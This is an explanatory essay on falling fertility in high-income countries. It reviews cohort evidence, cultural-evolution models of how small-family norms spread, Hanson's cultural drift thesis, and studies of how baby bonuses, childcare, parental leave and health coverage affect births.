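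These explanations work less well for recent declines. *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (Kearney and Levine, 2026) points out that rich countries where more women work no longer have lower fertility than others. Most women there now expect to have jobs, so the question is how hard it is to combine a job with children. *The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin, 2025) argues that this depends partly on men. Women gain more than men from abandoning traditional roles. If men seem unlikely to change, some women with careers have no children, and others wait until it is too late.

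Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick add that most of the recent fall in births has taken place outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling, who usually lose the least in wages by having children. They find that none of the usual mechanisms fits this pattern, and conjecture that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

They also note that small changes in behaviour can have large effects on fertility because children come in whole numbers. For example, ten women might have had 18 children between them. If one stops at two children instead of three, and two others have none instead of two, the total falls to 13 and the average falls from 1.8 to 1.3, even though the other seven women have changed nothing. However, "modernity" is a very broad cause, and the conjecture will be hard to test until someone specifies which parts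 of modern life matter.

### Each cohort further behind

A low TFR might only mean that women are having their children later. To rule this out, Kearney and Levine compare how many children women born in different years have had by the same age. They do this for Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and the United States.

An earlier chart by Kearney, Levine and Luke Pardue, republished by the American Economic Association, shows that American women who reached adulthood in 1992, 1997 and 2002 had very similar birth histories, averaging one child by 25 and two by about 35. Those who reached adulthood in 2007 had fewer children at the same ages, and Kearney and Levine's 2026 paper shows the gap widening in more recent cohorts. *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the share of women still childless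 at 30 has risen to nearly half or more in the youngest cohorts of every country studied.

These women could still catch up, since someone born in 1995 will not turn 44 until 2039. But Kearney and Levine doubt they will, because the gaps are large and conceiving gets harder with age.

In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025), Kearney and Levine argue that short-term changes in prices or incomes cannot explain this pattern. They attribute it to "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has a smaller place in the lives young adults plan. They cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of American adults said an enjoyable career was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, 61% said the same of close friends, and 26% said the same of having children.

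*Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) provides evidence that priorities have changed over time, which a single survey can't show. It finds that people intend to have fewer children than they did a decade earlier, and that the largest contributor is a decline in the belief that men or women need children to lead a fulfilled life. This change may itself have economic causes. Kearney and Levine allow that large and lasting changes in prices or incomes might affect young people's plans. Such changes could also lead each cohort to have fewer children than the one before.

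### Which drives stopped producing births?

The clearest break is between sex and conception. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that, on the mismatch view, efficient contraceptives can cut the link between the two. The history suggests this happened in two steps. Couples first limited births on a large scale by methods that took restraint or carried risks. Modern contraception then made limiting births easier and more reliable. Neither step required the sexual drive to weaken.

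The drive to care for children persists, but one or two children can satisfy it. Swedish birth rates from 1900 to 1950 fit this account, since they fell most at the ages when many women already had children. They don't prove it, because they would look the same if parents wanted another child but could not afford one. Kearney and Levine report that parents in many rich countries now spend more time and money on raising children. A strong attachment to the children people already have can therefore make another one less likely.

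Childlessness needs a different explanation. *The Economics of Childlessness* (Baudin, de la Croix and Gobbi, 2026) estimates the share of women who would never have a child if a single year's rates of first births continued. It is about a quarter in several Western countries and more than a third in Finland, Japan and Spain. Like the TFR, this measure can mislead when women are only delaying births, but some of those who delay will never have a child. The drive to care for infants acts mostly after a birth, so it does little to bring about the first one. First births used to follow from sex, but now they usually depend on a decision to have a child, which competes with careers, friendships and other things people value. Cultural transmission may also play a part, if people copy small families from those they admire.

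### Wanted children and evolution's target

Whether a couple has "too few" children depends on the standard. If they have two healthy children but could have raised five, they fall short of evolution's target, but not of their own unless they wanted more than two.

Surveys suggest that family size has mostly moved with the number of children people want. In 1994 the economist Lant Pritchett found that countries where women wanted fewer children also had lower fertility. Vogl reports that later researchers, who followed the same countries over time, found a relationship about 90% as strong. Such surveys can understate unwanted births because mothers may be reluctant to say they did not want a child they have. Researchers who recorded women's wishes before counting births found somewhat more unwanted births, but still a close match. Most of the fall in births since the Second World War therefore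 reflects a fall in the number of children people want.

In countries with high fertility, some women still have more children than they want. Helping them avoid unwanted pregnancies serves their goals, but it also lowers the birth rate and so reduces the reproduction that evolution selected for. In countries with low fertility, obstacles such as those Goldin describes can leave people with fewer children than they hoped for. The newspaper Eastern Mirror (2025) reports that the United Nations Population Fund regards this lack of free choice, not the size of the population, as the real crisis. By that standard, it is not a problem when someone who wants no children has none.

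The size of the gap also depends on which question people are asked. Stone writes that answers about the ideal number of children are fairly stable, while answers about intentions change with people's finances and relationships. The gap between intentions and births may therefore be much smaller than the gap between ideals and births.

Suppose women in some country want 2.0 children on average and have 1.5. A policy that removed every obstacle to having the children they want would raise fertility by a third, but still leave it slightly below replacement. The gap between wanted and actual births would also close, with no extra births, if women came to want only 1.5 children, which falling intentions suggest could happen.

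## Did cultural transmission itself lower fertility?

Surveys suggest that family size fell mostly because people came to want fewer children. They may have learned this preference from each other. If people copy the careers and family sizes of teachers, colleagues and celebrities, low fertility can spread even though those who adopt it leave fewer descendants. Culture would then have helped to weaken the link between human drives and births, which is a reason to doubt that it will easily restore that link.

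Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how beliefs and habits spread, have modelled several ways cultural transmission could lower fertility. Colleran divides a fertility decline into three phases (the origin, spread and maintenance of low fertility) and notes that each may have different causes. Most of the models deal with the spread. They start with some people who already favour small families and calculate when others will come to favour them too.

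### Fewer births but more converts

Genes pass only from parents to children (vertical transmission). People learn norms from their parents too, but also from peers (horizontal transmission) and from unrelated older people (oblique transmission). A teacher with no children can therefore influence the norms of hundreds of pupils.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this can outweigh a difference in births. High-fertility parents raise three surviving children and low-fertility parents raise two, and all children start with their parents' trait. Each generation then has $k$ rounds of contact. In each round, a high-fertility person who meets a low-fertility one converts with probability $s$, and nobody converts the other way. While the low-fertility trait is rare, nearly everyone its carriers meet is a possible convert, so their number grows by a factor of $1+s$ per round. The trait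 spreads if this growth outweighs the difference in births:

$$(1+s)^k > \frac{3}{2}$$

If the high-fertility trait is the rare one, nearly everyone its carriers meet might convert them, and only a share $1-s$ keep the trait in each round. It survives if

$$\frac{3}{2}(1-s)^k > 1$$

| Conversion rate $s$ | Rounds $k$ | $(1+s)^k$ | $\frac{3}{2}(1-s)^k$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.28 | 1.16 | High fertility persists |
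| 0.10 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.89 | Low fertility takes over |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1.63 | 0.90 | Low fertility takes over |
| 0.10 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.09 | High fertility persists |

Having 50% more children is a huge advantage by the standards of natural selection, but a 10% chance of conversion in each of five rounds is enough to cancel it. Doubling the number of rounds does about as much as doubling the conversion rate. Schools, cities and mass media plausibly add rounds, while groups such as the Amish remove them by limiting contact with outsiders.

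The illustration doesn't explain why conversion should run towards small families. Each of the models below gives a different reason.

### Copying successful people

Working out which habits lead to success is hard, so people often copy those who are already successful or respected. This prestige bias saves effort, but copiers may pick up habits that had nothing to do with the success. In *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, the economist Robin Hanson mentions an experiment in which people heard an expert's view on student activism and then gave their own. They were as likely to adopt the view of an expert on the Ming dynasty as that of an expert on activism.

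Hanson's post discusses *Not by Genes Alone* (2004), in which Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd use prestige bias to explain part of the fall in fertility. Modern economies need managers and professionals, and many people compete for these jobs because they bring high pay and status. Those who delay marriage and children to study and work have an advantage, so they are more likely to reach the top, where more people notice and copy them. The people who copy them may want only the career, not a small family, but end up with fewer children because they pursue it.

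Boyd and Richerson made a related argument in the 1980s, when they distinguished biological parents from "cultural parents", who pass on ideas rather than genes. In Colleran's example, most people can become parents, but only one person can become a company's chief executive. If the winners of such contests are even slightly more visible than parents, their values will reach more people. Richerson and Boyd also warn that prestige bias can escalate, much as mating preferences may have exaggerated the peacock's tail. Once people admire long training and hard work, those who want admiration may keep training longer and working harder.

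Prestige bias, the tendency to copy successful people, fits the definition of a proxy. Copying them was a reasonable way to leave descendants as long as success brought more surviving children. People still copy them skilfully, but the behaviour they copy now often delays or prevents births.

In this account, high-status people must have small families before others can copy them. Historical declines did start among the wealthier classes, but prestige bias doesn't explain why. Hanson suggests that wealthy parents could raise their children's status by having fewer of them and spending more on each. The highest-status families would then tend to be small, and others would copy them. He thinks this explanation fits earlier centuries better, and that Richerson and Boyd's fits the present. The Uppsala study supports the link between small families and children's later status. But people from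 higher-status homes there also had slightly more children, so copying the elite doesn't always lower fertility.

### Hearing less from relatives

The kin influence hypothesis attributes falling fertility to a change in who people talk to, rather than whom they admire. Relatives share genes, so selection may have left people with a slight tendency to encourage relatives, but not friends or colleagues, to reproduce. In a village where most conversation is between relatives, the shared norms will favour births. As schools, migration and jobs outside the home bring people into more contact with non-relatives, those norms gradually change. A new norm might be that every child needs their own bedroom, which would be enough to stop a couple with a three-bedroom house from having a third child.

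In work that a journal published in 2007, Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006), in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, tested whether people really do favour their relatives' reproduction in this way. They recruited 379 women, mostly British, and gave each of them one of 16 stories. In every story a childless woman called Nicola asks an older woman, Barbara, whether she should have a baby. Barbara is Nicola's mother in half of the stories and her friend in the other half. Nicola is in her early twenties or early thirties, and is in one of four situations:

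- happily married, with a successful career
- married, with two young stepsons
- married to a man who is dying of a brain tumour
- single, and planning to raise a child alone

Each participant wrote Barbara's reply and then gave her own opinion. The researchers predicted that women playing the mother would favour pregnancy more than women playing the friend if raising a child would be easy, and less if it would be hard.

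Whether Barbara was a mother or a friend made no significant difference to the replies. It did affect the participants' own opinions afterwards, but the effect depended on the situation. When Nicola's husband was dying, the odds of favouring pregnancy were about 0.29 times as high among women who had played the mother as among those who had played the friend. In the two easier situations, the odds were about twice as high for the mother role, but that difference was not statistically significant on its own. Social norms had a much clearer effect on the replies. The odds of advising Nicola to have the baby were about a tenth as high when she was single as when her husband was dying, although she would be raising the child alone in both cases.

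Newson and colleagues read this as evidence of a weak bias towards relatives' reproductive success. However, the hypothesis is about what people tell their relatives, and the effect was missing from what participants wrote to Nicola. A mother who wanted to spare her daughter hardship, but did not care about grandchildren, might also advise her against having a dying man's baby.

Newson and colleagues also used a model to show that a weak bias could have large effects over generations. Each young person learns a high- or low-fertility norm from one parent, whose influence has weight $A$, and one non-parent, whose influence has weight $1-A$. Parents who hold the low-fertility norm sometimes teach the high-fertility one anyway, with probability $B_P$. Non-parents who hold the high-fertility norm sometimes teach the low-fertility one, with probability $B_N$. If we ignore the difference in births,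 the share of people with the high-fertility norm settles at

$$\hat{p} = \frac{A B_P}{A B_P + (1-A) B_N}$$

If the two biases are equally strong, this share is $A$, so the high-fertility norm falls from 90% of people to 30% when the weight of parents falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Weaker biases only make the change slower. The extra children of high-fertility parents raise the share somewhat but do not necessarily prevent the fall.

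The result depends on non-relatives actively steering people towards small families. If they were neutral, $B_N$ would be zero and the high-fertility norm would eventually spread to everyone, however little influence parents had. The role-play compared mothers with friends, so it couldn't show whether friends discourage births or only encourage them less than mothers do.

### Longer lives and more schooling

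Lower death rates reduce the number of births that parents need, but Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, propose another connection. In their simplest model, fast and slow reproducers compete for limited room and die at the same rate, $d$. Their birth rates are $r_f$ and $r_s$. Fast reproducers switch to the slow way of life more often than the reverse, and $\beta$ measures the difference. Slow reproducers take over completely if the death rate is low enough:

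$$d < \frac{r_s}{1 + (r_f - r_s)/\beta}$$

With birth rates of 0.08 and 0.064 and $\beta$ at 0.01, this threshold is about 0.025. Fast reproducers take over if the death rate is above about 0.031, and the two groups coexist at death rates in between. The death rate matters because each death makes room for a birth, and fast reproducers fill most of that room. When fewer people die, less room opens up, and persuasion has more time to work in each generation.

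Wodarz and colleagues then simulated a demographic transition by gradually lowering the death rate in a growing population. The average birth rate halved within two or three generations, though they had chosen the model's other values to produce roughly that speed. In another version, the birth rate could take any value and people sometimes copied it inaccurately. Low death rates then made the birth rate fall until the population died out, because nothing in the copying process stopped the decline at replacement level.

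These results assume that slow reproducers have more social influence than fast ones, which Wodarz and colleagues admit nobody understands in detail. They also assume that the population is crowded in some way, since the death rate doesn't affect which trait wins if growth is unlimited. The model also fits France poorly, because births there began to fall without a long earlier decline in deaths.

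Denton, Kendal and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*, focus on schooling instead. Cultural niche construction means that one cultural trait changes the conditions in which another spreads. In their model, parents pass on a preference for a high or low level of education. People learn whether to accept contraception from their parents and then from their peers, and acceptance spreads faster between peers in an educated population. Couples in which both partners accept it have a fraction $f$ fewer children than couples in which neither does. If everyone already prefers a high level of education and parents are equally likely to pass on either view of contraception, acceptance can spread from a few people when

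$$1 - \frac{f}{2} > \frac{1}{1 + h(1-\psi)(1+\gamma)}$$

Here $h$ is the strength of transmission between peers, $\psi$ is people's tendency to conform to the majority, and $\gamma$ is the boost from education. Suppose accepting couples have 60% fewer children, so the left-hand side is 0.7, and $h$ is 0.2. Without conformity or a boost from education, the right-hand side is 0.83 and the idea dies out. A boost of 1.25 lowers the right-hand side to 0.69, so the idea spreads despite the lower fertility. Even slight conformity ($\psi = 0.1$) then raises it to 0.71 and stops the spread.

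Conformity slows the spread of contraception until more than half of the population accepts it. After that, conformity speeds up the spread and makes it harder for the old norm to return. It would also hinder any later attempt to raise fertility, because people who want large families would start as the minority.

If education also lowers mortality, the model can reproduce the usual delay between falling deaths and falling births. The delay appears when contraception needs the boost from education to spread; otherwise, deaths and births start to fall together. The timescale is less realistic. Denton and colleagues show runs of 330 and 500 generations, whereas Britain's long fall in births took about two. Their parameter values are only examples, so this mismatch doesn't refute the mechanism, but the model doesn't yet account for the speed of real declines.

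### Evidence from the field

The models show that copying could lower fertility, but not how much of the actual decline it caused. Colleran reports that evidence of social transmission has been hard to find in populations where the decline is just beginning, which is where most evolutionary anthropologists have looked. Studies of populations further into the transition, including her own work in rural Poland, have found strong effects that fit the cultural models. Copying may matter more once small families are common, or researchers may be unable to detect it earlier. If a village has few contraceptive users and they don't cluster among friends, people may not be copying each other, or nearly everyone may be conforming to the old norm.

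There is some evidence that neighbouring groups influence each other's fertility. Later fertility declines began at lower levels of economic development than earlier ones, especially where people shared a language, ethnicity or religion with a group whose fertility had already fallen. A version of the education model with several connected populations produces the same pattern, because people in less educated groups can learn low-fertility norms from more educated ones. The link between newspaper coverage of the 1877 birth-control trial and falling British fertility also suggests social influence.

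Schooling is harder to interpret. Denton and colleagues cite a 2020 worldwide analysis in which women's years of schooling correlated more strongly with a lower total fertility rate than national income, contraceptive use or family planning programmes did. But schooling exposes women to new ideas and raises the wages they would lose by staying at home, so the correlation fits both the cultural and the economic explanation.

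The influence of prestige is similarly hard to isolate. People who see that successful parents have two children may imitate them without thinking, or may reasonably conclude that having a small family is advantageous. Colleran points out that these two kinds of copying are very hard to tell apart. A 2013 paper by Shenk and colleagues, which Colleran cites, compared models of fertility decline and found stronger support for the economic ones.

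Colleran's review also casts doubt on some of the models' assumptions. The education model treats accepting contraception as a step towards fewer births, but in sub-Saharan Africa users often have more children than non-users, and people everywhere may use it to space births rather than to stop them. The kin influence hypothesis assumes that relatives encourage births, but in field studies relatives' effects vary widely. Most of the models also assume that everyone has equal access to information and freedom to act on their preferences, and leave out income differences.

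The best-supported conclusion is that ideas about family size spread between people and can speed up a fertility decline already under way. The evidence that copying started these declines is much weaker. Where copying does matter, it probably works together with wages, schooling and mortality, since these affect who becomes prominent and what others learn from them.

### Hanson's cultural drift

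In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson says he began with falling fertility and found roughly half a dozen cultural trends that seemed to contribute to it. He wondered why so many pushed in the same direction, which led him to the broader theory that the process that once kept cultures viable had broken down.

His argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of behaviour. An individual or a firm can try out a new tool, and others can copy it if it works, so technology still improves quickly. Norms about marriage, schooling or law are harder to vary alone because other people enforce them. Hanson compares these norms to the features that all members of a species must share in order to breed. They improve mainly when whole cultures compete and the worse ones disappear. In *Our Big Oops* and the interview, he argues that four conditions for this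 have deteriorated:

| Condition | About 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Rival cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One or two hundred national cultures, under a single global elite culture |
| Selection between them | War, famine and disease often destroyed failing cultures | Cultures rarely die, and differences in fertility act slowly |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
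| Change within cultures | Most people tried to keep old customs | Activists and youth movements try to change them |

Hanson compares this to driving too fast on a winding road with poor steering. Cultures may drift at random or slide back towards the habits of foragers, with more leisure and travel and less religion, work and fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups that double every 20 years would dominate within a few centuries.

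Hanson admits that the remedies are difficult and have serious drawbacks. Dividing the world into many isolated cultures would restore variety but slow innovation. More poverty, war and disease would restore selection but cause terrible suffering. He has also proposed letting markets run more of life, including parts of child-rearing and government. He prefers to steer cultures deliberately, which would require better knowledge of how to manage them, more competent governments, and citizens who care about their culture's long-term survival.

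*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by the blogger who interviewed Hanson, is sympathetic but finds no workable solution. Children from small experimental communities tend to join the mainstream unless the community is very insular, and most people dislike insular communities. Governments that have tried to redesign their cultures have mostly failed, often with terrible consequences.

### Is adaptive the same as good?

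The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replaced liberal societies, cultural selection would be working as it should. Hanson tells people to look at culture from the outside, but the losses he fears, such as less innovation and liberty, are bad by the standards of his own culture. The post suggests that he could say, without any theory of cultural evolution, that his culture is shrinking and that this is a pity.

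Hanson answers that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else. That is a good reason to care about survival, but it makes survival a means rather than the measure of a good culture. A change that lowers births may still be worth having, as many people would say of women's access to careers. In the interview, Hanson recommends choosing the few things one values most, such as open inquiry, and combining them with something adaptive. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* raises a related worry that his position is circular, because he wants to protect parts of his culture from selection while blaming weak selection for its troubles.

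Another objection is that low fertility is Hanson's only clear example, and the one he calls most plausible. He also suspects that drift lies behind mental illness, drug addiction, complicated laws and excessive spending on education and medicine. These may be real problems, but he doesn't show that they make cultures less likely to survive, or that weak competition between cultures caused them. If the process had broken down in general, we should expect several well-documented failures. A single failure could have a more specific cause, such as contraception or prestige bias.

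Hanson's forecast that innovation will stop is also uncertain. It relies partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results are not a forecast. Boyd thinks universities and other specialized institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing, but doubts it will arrive in time. The blogger considers this too pessimistic given recent progress in AI.

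Stronger competition between cultures might not raise fertility. Colleran suggests that low fertility may persist partly because it benefits whole societies. Countries with fewer births can become richer for a time, because a larger share of their people are of working age. Rich countries attract migrants, and other countries imitate them. If so, selection between cultures has favoured small families, and stronger competition could spread them further.

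Changing what people admire may be more promising than bringing back harsh selection. A commenter under *Hail Richerson & Boyd* suggests that if prestige lowered fertility, it might also raise it. The models allow this, because nothing in them requires admired people to have few children. But admired people would need to have large families, and others would need to notice and copy that. As long as prestigious careers take up the years in which people could have children, those who succeed in them will tend to have small families.

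## How many births do payments, leave and childcare add?

Governments usually try to raise births by making children cheaper or easier to combine with a job, rather than by changing whom people admire. They offer cash, childcare, parental leave or medical care. The best studies suggest that many of these policies add a few percent to births and that large expansions of childcare or leave can add more. Researchers disagree about how many of the extra children parents would have had anyway, a few years later.

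### Finding a fair comparison

Simply comparing places with more and less of a policy can give the wrong answer. In Norway, municipalities with more childcare had lower fertility. Childcare had probably expanded fastest where mothers found it hardest to combine work and family, and where births were already low. When Rindfuss and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between municipalities, more childcare was associated with more births.

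To measure a policy's effect, researchers need to know how many births there would have been without it. Since nobody can observe that, they look for a natural experiment, in which a rule or a date exposes some people to the policy but not others who are otherwise similar. One common design, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in two places:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{after} - T_{before}) - (C_{after} - C_{before})$$

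Here $T$ is the birth rate where the policy applies and $C$ is the rate where it doesn't. Suppose births per 1,000 women rise from 50 to 54 in a province with a new bonus, and from 48 to 49 in a neighboring province without one. The estimated effect is four minus one, or three births per 1,000 women. This is right only if the two provinces would have followed parallel trends without the bonus, and researchers can check whether the trends were parallel only for the years before the bonus began.

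Another design, regression discontinuity, compares people just on either side of a cut-off. If a law gives longer leave to parents of children born on or after 1 July, parents of children born in late June make a good comparison group, as long as nobody could time a birth to qualify.

*Effects of policy on fertility* (Bergsvik, Fauske and Hart, 2020) reviews 57 papers of this kind, selected from about 17,000 records. All cover policies introduced after 1970 in Europe, the United States, Canada or Australia. The published version, *Can Policies Stall the Fertility Fall?* (Bergsvik, Fauske and Hart, 2021), covers 35 studies. A later chapter, *Causal analysis of policy effects on fertility* (Hart, Bergsvik and colleagues), adds newer work and evidence from Israel and South Korea but leaves out welfare reforms.

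### Cash

Quebec's baby bonus is the most closely studied payment. From 1988 the province paid families up to $8,000 after a birth, with the largest sums for third and later children. The economist Kevin Milligan compared births in Quebec and the rest of Canada before and after the change, and checked whether third births rose more than first and second births. According to Hart and colleagues, his results suggest that the bonus raised fertility by 12%.

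Stone (2025), in *Expand the Child Tax Credit*, lists Milligan's estimates by birth order. The bonus was worth 5% of GDP per head for a first child, 11% for a second and 85% for a third, and births rose by 4%, 9.7% and 17.2%. It is good evidence for a causal effect that births rose most where the payment was largest. But the payment for a third child was 17 times the payment for a first, and the response was only about four times as large. (Stone puts the overall rise at 5.5%, less than half of the figure in the chapter, so even the size of this well-known result is unsettled.)

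Milligan could follow families for only about five years. Parent and Wang studied a similar expansion of Quebec's family allowances in the 1970s and found a rise of about the same size after five years, but none after fifteen. Another study found that the 1988 bonus had no effect on completed fertility. Malak, Rahman and Yip, in *Baby Bonus, anyone?*, had data for a longer period and found both a temporary and a permanent effect. Stone lists their estimates as 9% in the short run and 2% in the long run. Quebec changed several other family policies over these decades, so it is hard to isolate the long-run effect of any one of them.

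Other payments had effects of similar size. Spain introduced a universal baby bonus in 2007, and births rose by about 5% over the next two and a half years, partly because fewer women had abortions. Larger bonuses in some Swiss cantons raised births by 5.5%, but only temporarily. But after a 1996 German reform gave low-earning couples more money for a first child, their first births fell relative to those of high earners.

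In Canada, Germany and Israel, people with higher incomes responded most strongly to payments, although one might expect a fixed sum to matter most to poor families. In South Korea, people with lower incomes responded most. Where richer couples responded more, they may have been closer to affording another child or may have heard more about the policy, but the studies don't show which explanation is right.

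### Childcare

The evidence that childcare has lasting effects is stronger. In Norway, the share of preschool children with a childcare place rose from almost nothing to about 60% over several decades. Rindfuss and colleagues found that each ten-percentage-point increase was associated with slightly more than 0.1 extra children per woman by age 35. Most families are nearly complete by then, so women having children earlier is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

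Hart and colleagues estimate that the whole expansion of childcare places made Norwegian families 44% larger than they would otherwise have been. This does not mean that families grew by 44% over the period, and the estimate assumes that the early and later places had similar effects.

In West Germany, expanding childcare for children under three raised births by 2.8% for every ten-percentage-point increase in coverage. A Belgian study found much larger effects, but Bergsvik and colleagues warn that it did not control for trends common to all municipalities. When Italian pension reforms made people retire later, fewer grandparents were free to help with childcare and their adult children had fewer babies, especially in close families.

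Childcare prices have weaker or more mixed effects on people who already have children. Sweden announced a cap on childcare fees in 1998 and introduced it in 2002, but first births among married couples had already risen by 9.8% in 2000. These couples were responding to the price they expected to pay, or perhaps to the message that the state would support them.

### Parental leave

Austria provides the clearest evidence on leave because a 1990 reform doubled it, from 12 to 24 months, for parents of children born after a cut-off date. The reform also gave mothers longer to have another child and qualify for benefits again. Lalive and Zweimüller compared mothers who gave birth just before the date with those who gave birth just after it. The second group were 14% more likely to have another child within three years, but only 5.7% more likely within ten, because mothers with the shorter leave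 partly caught up.

This comparison probably misses part of the reform's effect. Both groups could expect 24 months of leave with their next child, so they differed only in their experience with their current child and in the deadline for the next. If the prospect of longer leave raised births in both groups, the comparison would not show that increase.

The same problem makes the disappointing Nordic results hard to interpret. Norway lengthened leave six times between 1987 and 1992, by three or four weeks each time. Fourteen years later, only one extension showed any sign of having led to more children, and that 1.6% increase was barely distinguishable from chance. Three more months of leave in Sweden had almost no effect on family size. These studies show that small changes in leave for an existing child have little effect on births, but not what would happen if a country had no paid leave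 at all.

In 2007, Germany replaced a means-tested parental benefit, which lasted up to 24 months, with one that paid part of a mother's previous earnings for 12 months. Raute compared high and low earners, who could expect different benefits for future children, and estimated that the reform raised high earners' annual chance of a birth by 16%. But Cygan-Rehm found that the poorest mothers, who lost money under the reform, became less likely to have another child.

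Leave reserved for fathers has not raised births. The Nordic studies found no general effect, and Spain's first 13 days of paid paternity leave reduced fertility by 5%. One explanation is that fathers who do more of the childcare also give up more for it, and then want fewer children.

### Health services

Medical care can raise or lower births because it includes maternity care and fertility treatment as well as contraception. When American insurers began covering adults under 26 on their parents' plans, births in that age group fell. A 2006 insurance reform in Massachusetts lowered births by 8% among unmarried women aged 20 to 34 and raised them by 1% among married women of the same age. Both groups may have come closer to the number of children they wanted at that time, although total births could fall as a result.

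Where American states made fertility treatment cheaper by requiring insurers to offer or cover it, first births to women over 35 rose by 32%, mainly among white women. But a later study found that first births came slightly later and the number of children women had over their lifetimes did not change. Some women may have waited longer because they expected treatment to be available.

A randomized experiment from the 1970s found one of the largest effects in this literature. Researchers assigned families in six American cities to different health insurance plans, and those with free care had 29% more births than those who shared the cost. But the free care lasted only three to five years, which gave families a reason to have a baby before it ended. The experiment therefore could not show whether they ended up with more children.

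### The price of reaching replacement level

Stone's brief also gives a widely repeated estimate of what additional births cost. It combines 58 effects from 43 studies of financial incentives and finds that a benefit worth 4% of GDP per head for each child goes with about 1% more births. Stone wrote the brief for the Institute for Family Studies, an American organization that argues for such payments, and Anderson (2026) repeats the figure for the institute in *Monetary Incentives Increase Fertility*.

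The 4% refers to the total a family can expect to receive during a child's eligible years, not to an annual payment. Stone discounts later payments when he adds them up, so $1,000 a year for 18 years is worth about $13,000, or 15% of American GDP per head in 2024. He expects a benefit of that size to raise births by 2 to 5% among women who receive it.

American fertility is just below 1.6 children per woman. Reaching 2.1 would require a rise of

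$$\frac{2.1}{1.6} - 1 \approx 31\%$$

Four times that is about 125% of GDP per head for every child. The estimate is uncertain because Stone's slope (the percentage rise in births for each 1% of GDP per head) ranges from 0.14 to 0.36. He also says effects on completed family size are about a third as large as short-run effects. The table converts each assumption into dollars, using his figures for GDP and discounting.

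| Assumption | Share of GDP per head | Total value per child | Equivalent per year for 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response (0.36) | 87% | $75,000 | $5,800 |
| Average response (0.25) | 125% | $108,000 | $8,300 |
| Weak response (0.14) | 223% | $193,000 | $14,900 |
| Average response, a third of it lasting | 375% | $325,000 | $25,000 |

The second row is consistent with Stone's own calculation that relying on cash alone would require a fully refundable tax credit of $7,000 to $9,000 per child. He thinks this would cost perhaps $550 billion to $800 billion more each year and calls it unfeasible. He proposes a smaller increase that might raise fertility by 3 to 10%.

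Governments pay for every birth because they can't tell which ones depend on the money. If a payment of $p$, measured in units of GDP per head, raises births by $p/4$, the cost of each additional birth is

$$\frac{p\,(1 + p/4)}{p/4} = 4 + p$$

Even a small bonus therefore costs about four times GDP per head, or $350,000 in the United States, for each child who would not otherwise have been born. The money still helps families, but bonuses are an expensive way to raise births.

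Only one case puts a payment of 125% of GDP per head within the range that researchers have studied. Stone values Poland's 2016 child benefit at 160% and lists a study in which it raised births by 27%, whereas a straight line would predict 40%. The next-largest increase in his list, worth 87% in a comparison of rich countries, raised births by 3%. Two large cuts also had smaller effects than the falls of about 20% that the line would predict. A German cut for low-income families in 2011, which he values at 87%, lowered births by 7%, and a British cut of 81% for third children in 2017 lowered third births by 4%.

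Stone also estimates that fertility rose by 0.09 to 0.18 births per woman in 17 countries that greatly expanded their benefits after 2000. The result depends heavily on the controls, and one of the four models he presents gives 0.59. He then built an artificial comparison for each country from others with similar histories. Among the 12 countries with a reasonably close match, fertility rose relative to the comparison in five, fell in two and showed no clear change in five. Bergsvik and colleagues excluded studies of national birth rates from their review because much else changes in a country at the same time.

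Published estimates may also be too high. Hart and colleagues report signs that researchers in this field favour results that just reach statistical significance. Many studies also test several groups of women separately. If a policy has no effect and researchers test ten independent groups at the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one false effect ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). But studies like the Austrian one capture only part of a reform, so their estimates are too low.

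### Do the extra births last?

Much the same reviewers have given different answers over time. In 2020, Bergsvik and colleagues concluded that universal payments had a temporary effect and that the evidence on leave was too weak to judge its effect. A year later, in *Can Policies Stall the Fertility Fall?*, their summary of the published review for Population Europe, they still called the effects of cash likely transitory but said that large childcare and leave reforms had lasting effects. In the later chapter, they and Wookun Kim saw growing evidence that cash could raise completed fertility too, though they still wrote in one summary box that the effect may be transitory.

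New studies explain part of this change, including the longer follow-up in Quebec. The reviewers also began to give more weight to reforms large enough to plausibly have an effect, so the Austrian result counts for more than the results from six Norwegian leave extensions of a few weeks each.

Lasting effects are also harder to detect than early ones. Over 15 years, people move away, governments change the rules again, and families in the comparison group become eligible for the same benefits, all of which hides real differences. A failure to find an effect on completed fertility is therefore weaker evidence against one than it appears. Still, when an effect shrinks as a study follows the same women for longer, as in Austria, the simplest explanation is that many of them had their children sooner.

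Stone argues that earlier births are worth having anyway. In the institute's 2024 survey, 22% of American women of reproductive age wanted a child within two years, but birth data suggest that only about 10% will have one. Pregnancy is also safer at 28 than at 35. He adds that shorter generations make a population grow faster. This is true in the long run only when fertility is above replacement. The long-run growth rate is roughly

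$$r \approx \frac{\ln R}{T}$$

where $R$ is the number of daughters who replace each woman and $T$ is the average age of mothers at birth. At a fertility of 1.6, $R$ is about 0.76. If $T$ falls from 30 to 28 years, the population eventually shrinks by 0.97% a year instead of 0.91%. Earlier births add people for a while, but they can't make up for small families.

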